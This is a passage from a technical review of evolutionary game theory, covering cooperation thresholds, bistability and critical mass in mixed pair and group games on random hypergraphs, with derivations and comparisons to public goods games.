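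| Cooperating partners | A cooperator earns | A defector earns | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | T | −0.1 |
| One | G | W | 0.5 |
| None | S | 0 | −0.1 |

Civilini and colleagues kept G and W between 0 and 1 and described them by a single number, a = 2(G − W). They compared a = 1, 1.5 and 2.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo can now move the boulder if at least two of them push. Each gains 1.1 if it moves, and anyone who pushes loses 0.1. Someone who pushes alone therefore earns −0.1, and someone who pushes with one or two others earns 1. Someone who doesn't push earns 1.1 if both others push and 0 otherwise. These are the payoffs for a = 2, with G = 1 and W = 0. Ada's help decides whether the boulder moves only if exactly one other person pushes, since one person can't move it alone and two don't need a third.

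When G is above W, the three-player game has four Nash equilibria in pure strategies, meaning outcomes in which no player can gain by switching alone. One is full defection. In each of the other three, two players cooperate and one defects. The defector earns T and would get only 1 by cooperating, while each cooperator earns G and would get only W by defecting. When G is below W, full defection is the only equilibrium.

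Sadekar (2025), in *Collective dynamics in evolutionary processes and strategic group interactions*, lists four conditions for a social dilemma among three players. Players must benefit when others cooperate, mutual cooperation must give a higher payoff than mutual defection, defectors must earn more than cooperators in the same group, and switching to defection must always raise a player's payoff. A game with G above W fails only the last condition, which makes it a relaxed dilemma. Cooperating is therefore sometimes a player's best reply in this three-player "Prisoner's Dilemma", whereas it never is in the two-player version.

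Defectors still earn more than the cooperators in their own group. With G = 0.75 and W = 0.25, for example, a lone defector earns 1.1 and its two partners earn 0.75 each. In a group with one cooperator, the defectors earn 0.25 each and the cooperator earns −0.1. Cooperators can nevertheless earn more on average, because a player who switches strategy changes the group. A player with one cooperating partner earns 0.25 by defecting and 0.75 by cooperating. Imitation can favour cooperators only because players compare their totals over many games rather than their payoffs from a game they just shared.

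### The simulated population

The main simulations had 1,500 players with an average hyperdegree of 20, which makes 30,000 places in games. At δ = 0.4, there were about 4,000 three-player games, with 12,000 of these places, and about 9,000 two-player games, with the other 18,000.

To build such a hypergraph, a program connects each possible pair of players with a small probability, then does the same for each possible trio. Civilini and colleagues give the formulas for these probabilities in the supplement to a 2023 preprint of their work. For 1,500 players and δ = 0.4, the probabilities are about 0.8% for a pair and seven in a million for a trio.

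This construction leaves out several features that can affect cooperation on their own. Nearly four in five players take part in 15 to 25 games, so there are no large hubs. Pairs and groups rarely overlap, with only about 1% of two-player connections joining players who also meet in a three-player group. Most players have many neighbours, about 28 on average at δ = 0.4, because each group adds two neighbours and each pair adds one.

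The comparison with ordinary networks depends on how many neighbours each player has. When T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, death-birth updating with weak selection favours cooperation on regular graphs with up to ten neighbours per player, even without groups. With 20 games per player, the pair connections alone are therefore unlikely to sustain cooperation.

Each player uses the same strategy in all its games and updates it by the Fermi imitation rule, comparing its total payoff with that of a random neighbour, who may be a partner in either kind of game. Civilini and colleagues set the selection strength w to 1/20, the reciprocal of the average hyperdegree. If defectors earn 0.1 more per game, their total lead over 20 games is 2, so a cooperator copies a defector with probability 52.5%, and a defector copies a cooperator with probability 47.5%. Because these probabilities are so close, the advantage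 of one strategy shows only over many decisions.

### Why the balance tips at one third

To calculate the threshold for a = 1, suppose that half the players cooperate. In a two-player game, a cooperator then earns 0.45 on average, which is 0.1 less than the 0.55 a defector earns.

In a three-player game, both partners cooperate a quarter of the time, and both defect a quarter of the time. Cooperating costs 0.1 in either case. In the remaining half of the games, exactly one partner cooperates, and cooperating gains 0.5. The average is

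¼ × (−0.1) + ½ × 0.5 + ¼ × (−0.1) = 0.2.

A cooperator thus gains twice as much from a three-player game as it loses in a two-player game. The gains and losses balance when players take part, on average, in two two-player games for every three-player game, which means δ = 1/3. Only a quarter of the games are then three-player games, because each of these involves three players rather than two.

The threshold is lowest when half the population cooperates. In the two-player game, cooperating yields 0.1 less than defecting at every cooperation level, because T − 1 and −S are equal. In the three-player game, the gain from cooperating depends on how often a player meets one cooperator and one defector, which happens most often when half the population cooperates. When either strategy is rare, a player's two partners usually both use the other one. So if cooperating does not yield more than defecting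 at a level of one half, it does not do so at any level.

### The jump in the simulations

Below the threshold, Civilini and colleagues found that full defection was the only stable outcome. Above it, a second stable state appeared, in which at least half the players cooperated. They located both states from the peaks of the quasistationary distribution, averaged over 1,500 runs. The peaks matched the levels that the equation for a well-mixed population predicts.

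Close to the threshold, a population of 1,500 is too small to show the transition clearly. At δ = 0.34, the predicted stable level of cooperation is 0.57 and the critical mass is 0.43, a gap of 0.14. By a linear estimate, random fluctuations around the stable level are typically about 0.11, so they can easily carry the population across the gap. At δ = 0.5, the typical fluctuation is only about 0.04 and the gap is 0.58, so the cooperative state lasts much longer.

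Civilini and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with 300, 500, 1,000 and 1,500 players and measured the susceptibility. Its peak became more pronounced as the population grew. They plotted the peak's position against 1/N and extrapolated to an infinite population, which gave a threshold of 0.334 ± 0.005, compared with the predicted 0.333. The two peaks in the distribution are further evidence that the transition is discontinuous.

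Villegas and Meloni later simulated the same game on random hypergraphs with 20,000 players, to compare with their model without group interactions. They found the same sudden onset of cooperation, with about 70% cooperators at δ = 0.4. This replication rules out the original study's small populations as the cause of the jump.

### The critical mass in the simulations

Civilini and colleagues also tracked the cooperation level over time in runs with 20 starting levels, at δ = 0.4 and a = 1.5. For these parameters, the equation gives a critical mass of 18%. Runs that started below this level typically ended in full defection, and those that started above it typically reached the cooperative state.

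Civilini and colleagues measured the critical mass indirectly, using a method they describe in the preprint's supplement. The runs start at random cooperation levels between 0 and 1. If the critical mass is 30%, about 30% of the runs start below it and end near full defection. The share of the quasistationary distribution below the dip between its two peaks should therefore equal the critical mass. The method relies on runs seldom switching between the two states, so it is least reliable near the threshold.

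Villegas and Meloni measured it more directly by starting 500 to 2,000 runs from each cooperation level and finding the level from which half the runs succeeded. This level also matched the unstable state of the equation.

Their formula for the chance of success shows how sharp the critical mass is. At δ = 0.5 and a = 1, the critical mass is 21% cooperators. A population of 1,500 has about an 87% chance of reaching the cooperative state if it starts with 26% cooperators, and about a 13% chance if it starts with 16%. With 20,000 players, success is nearly certain from 26% and failure nearly certain from 16%.

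### Deriving the payoff difference

For general payoffs, suppose the population is well mixed and a fraction ρ cooperates. A cooperator's average payoff per game is

π_C = (1 − δ)[ρ + (1 − ρ)S] + δ[ρ² + 2ρ(1 − ρ)G + (1 − ρ)²S],

and a defector's is

π_D = (1 − δ)ρT + δ[ρ²T + 2ρ(1 − ρ)W].

The first part of each formula comes from pair games and the second from group games. In a pair game, a cooperator's advantage over a defector is

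ρ(1 − T) + (1 − ρ)S,

and in a group game it is

ρ²(1 − T) + aρ(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)²S.

Subtracting the pair formula from the group formula gives the effect of replacing a pair game with a group game. Both ρ² − ρ and (1 − ρ)² − (1 − ρ) equal −ρ(1 − ρ), so every term has the same factor, and the result is

ρ(1 − ρ)(a + T − S − 1).

With b = T − S − 1 and c = a + b, this is cρ(1 − ρ). A fraction δ of the games are group games, so the total difference is

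π_C − π_D = ρ(1 − T) + (1 − ρ)S + cδρ(1 − ρ).

The first two terms give the straight line of the ordinary two-player game. The last term adds a hump that is zero at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 and highest at ρ = 0.5. Civilini and colleagues write the formula in expanded form, as S + (cδ − b − 2S)ρ − cδρ².

The hump depends on b as well as a because the group game also changes how often players receive T and S. Even if G and W are equal, a cooperator in a group earns no less than a defector when exactly one partner cooperates, whereas a cooperator in a pair always earns less than a defector would.

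### Deriving the threshold

A mixed state is at rest when π_C − π_D is zero. Dividing that condition by ρ(1 − ρ) and rearranging gives

cδ = (T − 1)/(1 − ρ) + (−S)/ρ.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both terms on the right are positive. Their sum is very large near ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 and has a single minimum in between. If cδ is below this minimum, there is no mixed equilibrium, and cooperators die out. If cδ is above it, there are two mixed equilibria, one on either side of the minimum.

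Setting the derivative to zero puts the minimum at

ρ = √(−S) / [√(T − 1) + √(−S)],

where the sum equals [√(T − 1) + √(−S)]². Multiplying out the square gives T − 1 − S + 2√(−S(T − 1)). Since T − 1 = b + S, this is b + √(−4S(b + S)). Dividing by c gives the threshold of Civilini and colleagues:

δ = [b + √(−4S(b + S))]/c.

For T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, b is 0.2 and the square root is also 0.2, so the threshold is 0.4/c. For a = 1, c is 1.2 and the threshold is 0.333. It falls to 0.235 for a = 1.5 and to 0.182 for a = 2.

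Above the threshold, the payoff difference is negative at low ρ, positive between the two solutions and negative again at high ρ. The lower solution is therefore unstable and the upper one stable. For these values of T and S, the condition reduces to ρ(1 − ρ) = 0.1/(cδ), so

ρ = ½[1 ± √(1 − 0.4/(cδ))].

At δ = 0.4 and a = 1, cδ is 0.48 and the square root is 0.41, so the solutions are 0.30 and 0.70. At δ = 0.5, they are 0.21 and 0.79. The table lists the critical mass first, then the stable cooperation level.

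| δ | a = 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | full defection only | full defection only | 0.35 and 0.65 |
| 0.3 | full defection only | 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.19 and 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.18 and 0.82 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 and 0.79 | 0.14 and 0.86 | 0.10 and 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.06 and 0.94 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

For fixed T and S, the outcome depends only on the product cδ, so adding group games is interchangeable with making each one more favourable to cooperation. The preprint also shows the same kind of jump when a varies and δ is fixed.

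The formula also sets a minimum for G − W. Even if every game has three players, δ cannot exceed 1, so a cooperative state requires

G − W ≥ √(−S(T − 1)).

For T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, the right side is 0.1. A game with G = 0.55 and W = 0.5 is a relaxed dilemma, in which two cooperators and a defector form a Nash equilibrium, but cooperation still cannot last in a well-mixed population. It also cannot last there in a strict dilemma, where G is below W.

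Conversely, even with the best payoffs, cooperators survive only if a minimum fraction of the games are group games. Because G and W lie between 0 and 1, a cannot exceed 2, so cooperators always die out if δ is below 0.182. Sadekar stresses this minimum because one might expect the cooperative equilibria of a single three-player game to be enough.

### The size of the jump depends on T and S

The cooperative state in the main simulations appears at a level of exactly one half because T − 1 equals −S. Other payoffs give other levels. The examples below all have a = 1.

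| T | S | Threshold in δ | Cooperation level at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1.1 | −0.001 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The games in the second and third rows have the same threshold but very different jumps. A larger temptation T lowers the level of cooperation in the cooperative state, because defectors gain more from being rare. A lower S raises the cooperation level at which the new state appears, but it also raises the critical mass, which equals that level at the threshold.

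As S approaches zero, the jump shrinks to zero and the threshold approaches 1/11. Villegas and Meloni identify this as a tricritical point, where a line of continuous transitions meets a region of discontinuous ones. If δ is below 1/11, cooperation grows continuously from zero as S rises through zero, just as it does in an ordinary two-player game. If δ is above 1/11, a cooperative state appears with a jump before S reaches zero, though the jump is small when δ is just above 1/11. Three-player games with G above W can therefore have either kind of transition.

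Varying S can also close the hysteresis loop, which varying δ cannot do. With δ fixed at 0.4 and a at 1, a large population of almost only defectors stays that way as S rises from a low value. When S reaches zero, the share of cooperators jumps to 77%. If S then falls, the share declines gradually to 55% and collapses only when S reaches about −0.15.

### Why full defection remains stable

At ρ = 0 the hump is zero, and the payoff difference equals S for every δ. A rare cooperator almost always plays against defectors and earns S whether it meets one or two at a time. It can earn the favourable payoff G only if another cooperator is in the same group.

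Suppose 1% of the population cooperates, all games have three players and a = 1. A cooperator then has exactly one cooperating partner in about 2% of its games. Averaged over all games, the gain from these is 0.01 and the loss from the others is 0.098. Cooperators therefore earn about 0.09 less per game than defectors and die out.

Larger groups alone would not change this. Villegas and Meloni give the corresponding formula for games with any number of players, and the only payoff difference left in it at ρ = 0 is between what a cooperator and a defector each earn among defectors. As long as the cooperator earns less, full defection is stable, whatever the payoffs in groups with several cooperators.

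Full cooperation, by contrast, is never stable in these Prisoner's Dilemmas, because a lone defector earns T in both pairs and groups while the cooperators around it earn about 1. Defectors therefore spread until so many players have exactly one cooperating partner in a group that the gain from cooperating there balances the losses elsewhere.

Group games thus make lasting cooperation possible but don't ensure it. At δ = 1 and a = 1, a large population still needs about 9% cooperators at the start. Even with the most favourable G and W, it needs about 5%. These figures assume that the first cooperators are placed at random in the hypergraph. Civilini and colleagues compare this critical mass to the number of initiators needed for social change in experiments with people.

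### Other update rules and selection strengths

Civilini and colleagues obtained consistent results under birth-death and death-birth updating. This check is useful because the order of birth and death matters a lot on regular graphs where players have few neighbours. In the hypergraphs, players have many neighbours, most of whom do not interact with each other, so the local competition that makes the order matter should be weak.

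They also varied the selection strength over at least two orders of magnitude and tried a wide range of average hyperdegrees, again with consistent results. Selection strength does not change the resting points of a large well-mixed population. In the simulations, the same held on random hypergraphs, where players take part in different numbers of games and so earn different total payoffs.

### Lattices without bistability

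The arrangement of the games mattered more. Civilini and colleagues placed the mixture of two- and three-player games on regular lattices (details are in the supplement to the published article). A cooperative state was still possible, but they observed no bistability above the threshold. Group games with G above W can therefore support cooperation on a lattice without producing the critical mass found on random hypergraphs.

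One possible reason is that a lattice can have a highly cooperative region next to a region of defectors, and the outcome then depends on which way the border between them moves. Villegas and Meloni note that in a finite number of dimensions, a discontinuous transition occurs at the parameter value where such borders stand still, not at the saddle-node point. On a random hypergraph, every player is only a few steps from every other, so the whole population is in one state or the other.

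If cooperation spreads between neighbouring regions by simple diffusion, a straight border between cooperators and defectors stays still at δ of about 0.39 for T = 1.1, S = −0.1 and a = 1. Below this threshold, the defectors advance, even where the cooperative state would be stable in a well-mixed population. Above it, the cooperators advance. There, even if a large lattice starts with few cooperators, chance is likely to produce a patch with enough of them to take over. Runs from many different starting levels would then end in the same state and show no bistability. On a real lattice, correlations between neighbours would shift the threshold.

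Another possible reason is that neighbouring groups on a lattice often share members. In *Hyperedge overlap drives explosive transitions in systems with higher-order interactions*, Malizia, Lamata-Otín and colleagues (2025) found that abrupt transitions and bistability occur only when groups of the same size share few members, so group interactions alone do not guarantee either. Their evidence comes from models of contagion and synchronization, so it only suggests what might happen in games. In the random hypergraphs of Civilini and colleagues, two groups seldom share more than one player, which fits this condition.

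Villegas and Meloni also simulated a three-player game on a triangular lattice, where each small triangle of neighbours formed a group. They found a continuous transition in the directed percolation class. But the well-mixed equation predicts a continuous transition too for the values they chose, G = 0.25 and W = 0.5, so their result does not show why bistability disappears on a lattice when G is above W.

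## What happens when defection always pays

In the three-player games that Civilini and colleagues simulated, G was above W, so a player with one cooperating and one defecting partner did better by cooperating. Setting G below W keeps the three-player groups but makes defecting the better choice whatever the partners do. If groups were enough to cause the jump, the jump would still occur with G below W.

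In a well-mixed population it does not. With a written out as 2(G − W), a cooperator's average advantage in a three-player game is

ρ²(1 − T) + 2ρ(1 − ρ)(G − W) + (1 − ρ)²S.

The three terms correspond to having two, one and no cooperating partners. Each term is the probability of that case times the gain from cooperating in it. If T is above 1, G is below W and S is below 0, all three gains are negative, so the sum is negative at every cooperation level. The formula for pair games is also negative under these conditions, so cooperators die out whatever the fraction of three-player games, δ.

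Group games can put cooperators at a greater disadvantage than pair games. With T = 1.1, S = −0.1, G = 0.5 and W = 0.7, a cooperator in a three-player game earns 0.2 less than it would by defecting when exactly one partner cooperates, and 0.1 less otherwise. If half the population cooperates, the average loss is 0.15 per three-player game, compared with 0.1 per pair game.

A large initial majority of cooperators doesn't help either. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of cooperators to defectors changes at a relative rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. If a cooperator's payoff is always at least 0.1 lower than a defector's, the ratio shrinks at least as fast as exp(−0.1t). A population that starts with 99% cooperators falls to 1% within 92 units of time.

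### Groups of any size

The same argument works for n players. Let g_k be the gain from cooperating when k of the other n − 1 players cooperate. In the notation used here, the general formula of Villegas and Meloni is

π_C − π_D = Σ (n−1 choose k) ρᵏ(1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ g_k,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to n − 1. The factors in front of g_k are the probabilities of meeting k cooperators, and they add up to 1. The formula is therefore an average of the gains, and if all the gains are negative, so is their average. Mixing groups of different sizes only averages negative numbers again.

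For defection always to pay, it has to pay in every group size that occurs, not just in a typical one. Suppose each cooperator pays 1 to add 4 to a pot that all members of the group share equally. In a group of six, the cooperator gets back 0.67 of that contribution, so defecting pays. But if half of a player's games are in pairs and half in groups of ten, the average size is still six, while the average return is (2 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2, so cooperating pays. Broom, Pattni and Rychtář (2018), in *Generalized Social Dilemmas*, found that when group sizes in such games varied randomly around a fixed average, more variation favoured cooperation because it produced more of the small groups where cooperating pays.

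The result also depends on how players imitate. In standard imitation, a player meets one random person and is more likely to switch if that person's strategy earns more. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) reviews theorems from 1980 onwards showing that this process eliminates any strategy that always earns less than another. If players instead look at several people before choosing whom to imitate, a common strategy may gain an advantage that outweighs a lower payoff.

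For example, suppose people play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs but learn from groups. Each player looks at three random people, considers the strategy that most of them use, and decides whether to copy it by the Fermi rule. With T = 1.1, S = −0.1, and w times the payoff difference equal to −0.1, full cooperation and full defection are both stable, and the critical mass is 55% cooperators. When almost everybody cooperates, defectors still earn more, but they are rarely a majority among three people, so few players consider copying them.

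### Why networks can be different

In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors face the same mix of partners, so the difference in their payoffs is an average of the gains from cooperating. On a network, cooperators may meet other cooperators more often than defectors do, which *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) calls positive assortment. A cooperator among cooperators can then earn more than a defector among defectors, even though each would earn more by defecting than by cooperating with the same partners.

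Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, give a formula for this in the linear public goods game, where cooperating loses money in every group if the multiplier r is below the group size, here written m. On a large hypergraph where each player belongs to k groups, weak selection favours cooperation if

r > m(k − 1)/k + m/(kη).

Here η depends on the network and on whom players consult before imitating. Suppose each player belongs to two groups of three. If players consult both partners in one group, η is 1 and the threshold is 3, the same as in a well-mixed population. If they consult one partner from each group, η is 5 and the threshold falls to 1.8. In the second case, selection favours cooperation at r = 2, even though a cooperator gets back only two thirds of its own contribution.

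"Favours" means that a given share of cooperators is more likely to take over a population of defectors than the same share of defectors is to take over a population of cooperators. Favouring cooperation in this sense doesn't show that there is a jump or a critical mass.

Network structure can also hurt cooperators. In the three-player game that Villegas and Meloni placed on a triangular lattice, where G was below W, cooperators died out unless S was above 0.262. In a well-mixed population, they would have survived with any S above 0.

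### Relaxed dilemmas

Civilini and colleagues conclude that group interactions offer "a novel solution to social dilemmas". In well-mixed populations, and in random hypergraphs that behave like them, this holds only if cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting in at least one group composition. In their model, raising δ replaces pair games where defecting always gives the higher payoff with group games where it sometimes doesn't, so the incentives change as well as the group size.

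One reply is that such games still count as social dilemmas, and Civilini and colleagues cite Broom, Pattni and Rychtář for this. Following Martin Nowak, Broom and colleagues accept games in which switching to defection pays only in some groups, and call them relaxed dilemmas. Lin and colleagues use a looser definition that doesn't require a gain from switching, so games with G above W qualify without being labelled "relaxed".

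Several well-known games are relaxed dilemmas in the sense of Broom and colleagues. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everybody receives a benefit V if at least one player pays a cost K. In the threshold version, at least L players must pay. In the Charitable Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, cooperators get nothing back from their own contributions, so defecting always gives a higher payoff. The table applies these rules to groups of three in a well-mixed population, with V = 1.1 and K = 0.1.

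| Game | Gain from cooperating with 0, 1 and 2 cooperating partners | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | full defection |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 1, −0.1, −0.1 | stable mixture with 70% cooperators |
| Threshold version, L = 2 | −0.1, 1, −0.1 | full defection or 95% cooperators, critical mass 5% |
| Threshold version, L = 3 | −0.1, −0.1, 1 | full defection or full cooperation, critical mass 30% |

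The version with L = 2 is the boulder game in which two people have to push, so it has the same payoffs that Civilini and colleagues use for a = 2. As K falls from a high value, a state with 50% cooperators suddenly appears at K = V/2. In the ordinary Volunteer's Dilemma, cooperation instead grows continuously from zero as K falls below V. No critical mass is needed there because a lone cooperator gains from volunteering. Whether a relaxed dilemma produces a jump therefore depends on which group compositions make cooperating the better choice.

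Such games can also be bistable without a hypergraph. Broom and colleagues studied threshold games played by groups drawn at random from a large population. Full defection was always stable, and in some cases there was a second stable outcome, either a mixture of cooperators and defectors or full cooperation.

Real examples of the conflict between individual and group include animals that share prey equally however hard each one hunted, and people who share food in hunter-gatherer societies. These examples make the temptation to free-ride plausible, but they don't show whether the dilemma is strict or relaxed. To determine that, we would need to know what an extra hunter gains by joining in, for each number of others already hunting. If a hunt succeeds only with a minimum number of hunters, a relaxed dilemma is a reasonable model.

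### Comparing payoffs in pairs and groups

A three-player game involves two partners, so it's not obvious how its payoffs should compare with those of a pair game. Civilini and colleagues used the same payoffs for both, including 1 for mutual cooperation. Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher‐order networks*, point out that a player who cooperates with two cooperators in separate pair games earns 2 in total. They therefore doubled the group payoff for mutual cooperation to 2, T to 2.2 and S to −0.2, and chose G and W separately.

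The threshold depends on how the group payoffs are scaled. In the 2024 model with a = 1, cooperation becomes possible at δ = 1/3. Doubling all the group payoffs, including G and W, would make a three-player game count twice as much and lower the threshold to 1/5. Doubling the other group payoffs but not G and W would raise it to 2/5. In all three cases, the new state appears at 50% cooperators. In a strict dilemma, scaling up the payoffs can't help cooperation, because the gains from cooperating stay negative.

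Doubling also makes it possible to tell when a group game is equivalent to two pair games. With one cooperating and one defecting partner, a cooperator gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 from two pair games and a defector gets 1.1. A group game with W − G = 0.2 therefore has the same payoff differences as two pair games. When W − G is between 0 and 0.2, defecting still always gives the higher payoff, but players give up less on average by cooperating in a group than in two pair games.

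### Separate strategies for pairs and groups

In the models so far, players use the same strategy in every game. People may behave differently in larger groups, although researchers disagree about how. According to *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, the classical view is that cooperation is harder in larger groups because each person's gain shrinks relative to the cost, but others reply that the gain need not shrink. In *Strategical incoherence regulates cooperation in social dilemmas on multiplex networks* (2015), Matamalas, Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues had already let players use different strategies in different layers of a network. In the long run, some players did so and others used one strategy in every layer.

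Sadekar and colleagues gave each player one strategy for pairs and another for groups of three. Their hypergraphs had 1,500 players, each with four pair games and two three-player games. They set W to 0.7 and varied W − G from −1.4 to 0.3, which covers both relaxed and strict dilemmas. (They describe G and W differently in words, but their payoff table uses the definitions given here.)

Players compare their total payoffs from both kinds of game and imitate by the Fermi rule. A player updating its pair strategy usually copies the other player's pair strategy, but with a certain probability it copies that player's group strategy instead. The same applies in reverse to group strategies. Behaviour learned in one kind of game can therefore spread to the other.

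Sadekar and colleagues also varied the overlap, which is the share of pairs who meet in a group as well. They started with full overlap and reduced it by swapping partners between pairs, so each player kept the same number of games. Every run began with half the players cooperating in each kind of game, and the results are averages over 400 runs.

Without cross-copying, players defected in pairs and cooperated in groups as long as W − G was below about −0.4, so 50% of all strategies were cooperative. Above that value, they defected in both. The table shows the results at half overlap as W − G rose.

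| Probability of cross-copying | Change in cooperation as W − G rises |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% up to about −0.4, then full defection |
| 0.1 | full cooperation below −1, majority lost at about −0.7 |
| 0.4 | slower decline, some cooperation left at about −0.1 |
| 0.8 | slowest decline, some cooperation left above 0 |

At W − G = −0.5, a little cross-copying reduced cooperation from about 50% to about 10%, probably because defection spread from pairs into groups. More cross-copying raised cooperation again, especially when overlap was high. At W − G = −0.1, overlap made no difference when the cross-copying probability was 0.3, but when it was 0.9, cooperation rose with overlap and became complete above 90% overlap.

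### What a well-mixed population would do

A calculation for a large well-mixed population helps to separate the effects of the payoffs from those of the network. If each player has only one strategy, the total payoff difference over four pair games and two group games is

−0.8 + ρ(1 − ρ)[0.8 + 4(G − W)].

Since ρ(1 − ρ) is at most 1/4, this first reaches zero at ρ = 1/2 and G − W = 0.6. Cooperation can then last only if G − W is at least 0.6, and it jumps to 50% when it appears.

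When players have separate strategies for pairs and groups, with no copying between the two, cooperation in pairs dies out, but cooperation in groups no longer has to make up for losses in pairs. The well-mixed equation predicts that cooperation in groups can last if W − G is at most −0.2. The limit in simulations is stricter, at about −0.4, so the equation is only a rough guide to a hypergraph where players have so few partners.

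Cross-copying spreads cooperative strategies between pairs and groups, but on average it doesn't change their total number. Each player has zero, one or two cooperative strategies, and an imitator's expected number moves towards that of the player it copies, however likely cross-copying is. Under weak selection, frequent cross-copying keeps cooperation at about the same level in pairs and groups, so the limit is −0.6, as with a single strategy.

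If defection always gives the higher payoff in both kinds of game, players with more cooperative strategies earn less, and others are less likely to copy them. Cooperation therefore dies out in a large well-mixed population at any probability of cross-copying. Yet when this probability was 0.7 in the simulations, 10% to 20% of strategies were cooperative in most strict dilemmas, and very high overlap sustained cooperation further. Payoffs and cross-copying alone can't explain this, so the structure of the hypergraph probably matters.

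Overlap is an obvious possible explanation, but it also changes the number of people a player meets. A player has four partners from pairs and four from groups, which makes eight different people without overlap but only four with full overlap. Having fewer partners can itself help cooperators, as it does on some ordinary networks. Fewer partners can't be the whole explanation, since overlap had no effect when cross-copying was rare, but separating the two effects would require a comparison with a fixed number of partners.

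The results also don't show whether cooperation in this model jumps, because they are averages over runs. Near a jump like the one in the single-strategy calculation, the critical mass is 50%, and every run started at 50%. Which runs succeeded would therefore depend on chance, and the average would change smoothly despite the jump.

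## Public goods games with constant, falling and rising returns

Civilini and colleagues could set G and W to any values between 0 and 1. A public goods game allows less freedom, because cooperators contribute to a pot that the whole group shares equally. The main remaining choice is how much each further contribution adds. It can add as much as the one before (constant returns), less (falling returns) or more (rising returns).

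### Constant returns on hypergraphs

With constant returns, players get back r/ℓ of each unit they contribute, where r is the multiplier and ℓ is the group size. A well-mixed population jumps from full defection to full cooperation at r = ℓ, without bistability.

Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks*, studied players who belong to particular groups. The standard method had been to take an ordinary network and form a group from each player and all their neighbours, which can create unintended games. For example, suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo form a group, and Cleo and Dan form a pair. On an ordinary network, Cleo's neighbours are Ada, Ben and Dan, so the method puts all four into one game. Ada then shares a pot with Dan, although they are not connected and cannot copy each other. On a hypergraph, all members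 of a game can copy each other.

Their simulations had 1,000 players and ran for 10,000 time steps. Within each simulation, all groups were the same size, from two to five players. The sparsest hypergraphs had just enough groups to connect everybody. *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions* (Wei, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives this minimum as (N/ℓ) ln N for N players in groups of ℓ, which is about 3,450 pairs or 2,300 groups of three. The average player then belongs to about seven groups, whatever their size.

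The imitation rule differed from the Fermi rule. A randomly chosen player compared its average payoff per game with that of the highest earner in one of its groups. The larger the difference, the more likely the player was to copy the highest earner, and it never copied anyone who earned less.

As Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues added groups, the threshold approached r/ℓ = 1, the value for a well-mixed population. The threshold was lower in sparse hypergraphs, especially those with larger groups. The researchers attribute this to density. The sparsest hypergraph of pairs contains about one in 145 of all possible pairs, while the sparsest hypergraph of trios contains only about one in 72,000 of all possible trios, so the latter is much further from a population in which anyone can meet anyone.

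Large groups have been found to be better for cooperation in sparse hypergraphs when r/ℓ, the share of a contribution that returns to the contributor, is held fixed. If r is fixed instead, larger groups start at a disadvantage, because the well-mixed threshold for r is 5 in groups of five and only 2 in pairs.

The length of the runs can also affect how sharp the step looks. The time a population needs to reach full cooperation or full defection is inversely proportional to the distance from the threshold. For groups of three, the formula of Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues gives about 1,400 steps at 1% below the threshold and almost 14,000 at 0.1% below. In the second case, a run of 10,000 steps would end while both strategies were still present. Mixed results very close to the threshold are therefore weak evidence of a stable mixture.

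### Constant returns in groups of several sizes

If group sizes vary but every group has the same r, contributors get back more of their own contribution in small groups than in large ones. A cooperator's average advantage over a defector still doesn't depend on how many others cooperate, so a well-mixed population switches from full defection to full cooperation at a single value of r, without bistability.

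The threshold is the average number of players per game, whatever the mix of group sizes. For example, if a quarter of the places in games are in groups of three and the rest are in pairs, there are nine pairs for every two groups of three. These 11 games have 24 places, so the threshold is 24/11, or about 2.18.

This fits *Evolutionary Dynamics of Group Cooperation on Heterogeneous Higher-Order Networks* (2025), which found that variation in group size had almost no effect on cooperation in public goods games but lowered the threshold in Snowdrift games with several players. The paper attributes the difference to the payoffs.

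In reality, r may depend on group size. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues let r grow as a power of group size and tried to infer the relation from records of collaborations in science and technology. They assumed that the observed pattern of groups resulted from people optimising their payoffs in the game. Their estimates differed between fields, but they depend on this assumption because the records do not include what anyone gained from collaborating.

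### Falling and rising returns

In *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006) describe biological cases of falling and rising returns. Some yeast cells release an enzyme that breaks down food, and neighbouring cells can eat the food too. The first producer may save the group from starvation, but further food is worth less as the cells fill up. By contrast, some enzyme reactions more than double in speed when the enzyme's concentration doubles, so each additional producer is worth more than the last.

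They model both cases with a single number, here called the returns factor d. The first cooperator in a group adds b to the group's total benefit, the second adds db, the third d²b, and so on. Returns fall if d is below 1, stay constant if d is 1, and rise if d is above 1. All ℓ members share the total equally, and each cooperator pays c. The ratio r is now b/c, the benefit of the first contribution divided by its cost.

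Wei and colleagues describe another possible source of rising returns. In their model, groups switch between a more productive and a less productive game, and groups with more cooperators are more likely to play the more productive one. An extra cooperator can therefore raise the value of everyone else's contribution.

Llabrés and colleagues use the returns factor to study when cooperation jumps. Suppose k of a player's partners cooperate. The player's own contribution then adds bdᵏ to the group's benefit, of which the player receives 1/ℓ. Measured in units of the cost, the gain from cooperating is

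(r/ℓ)dᵏ − 1.

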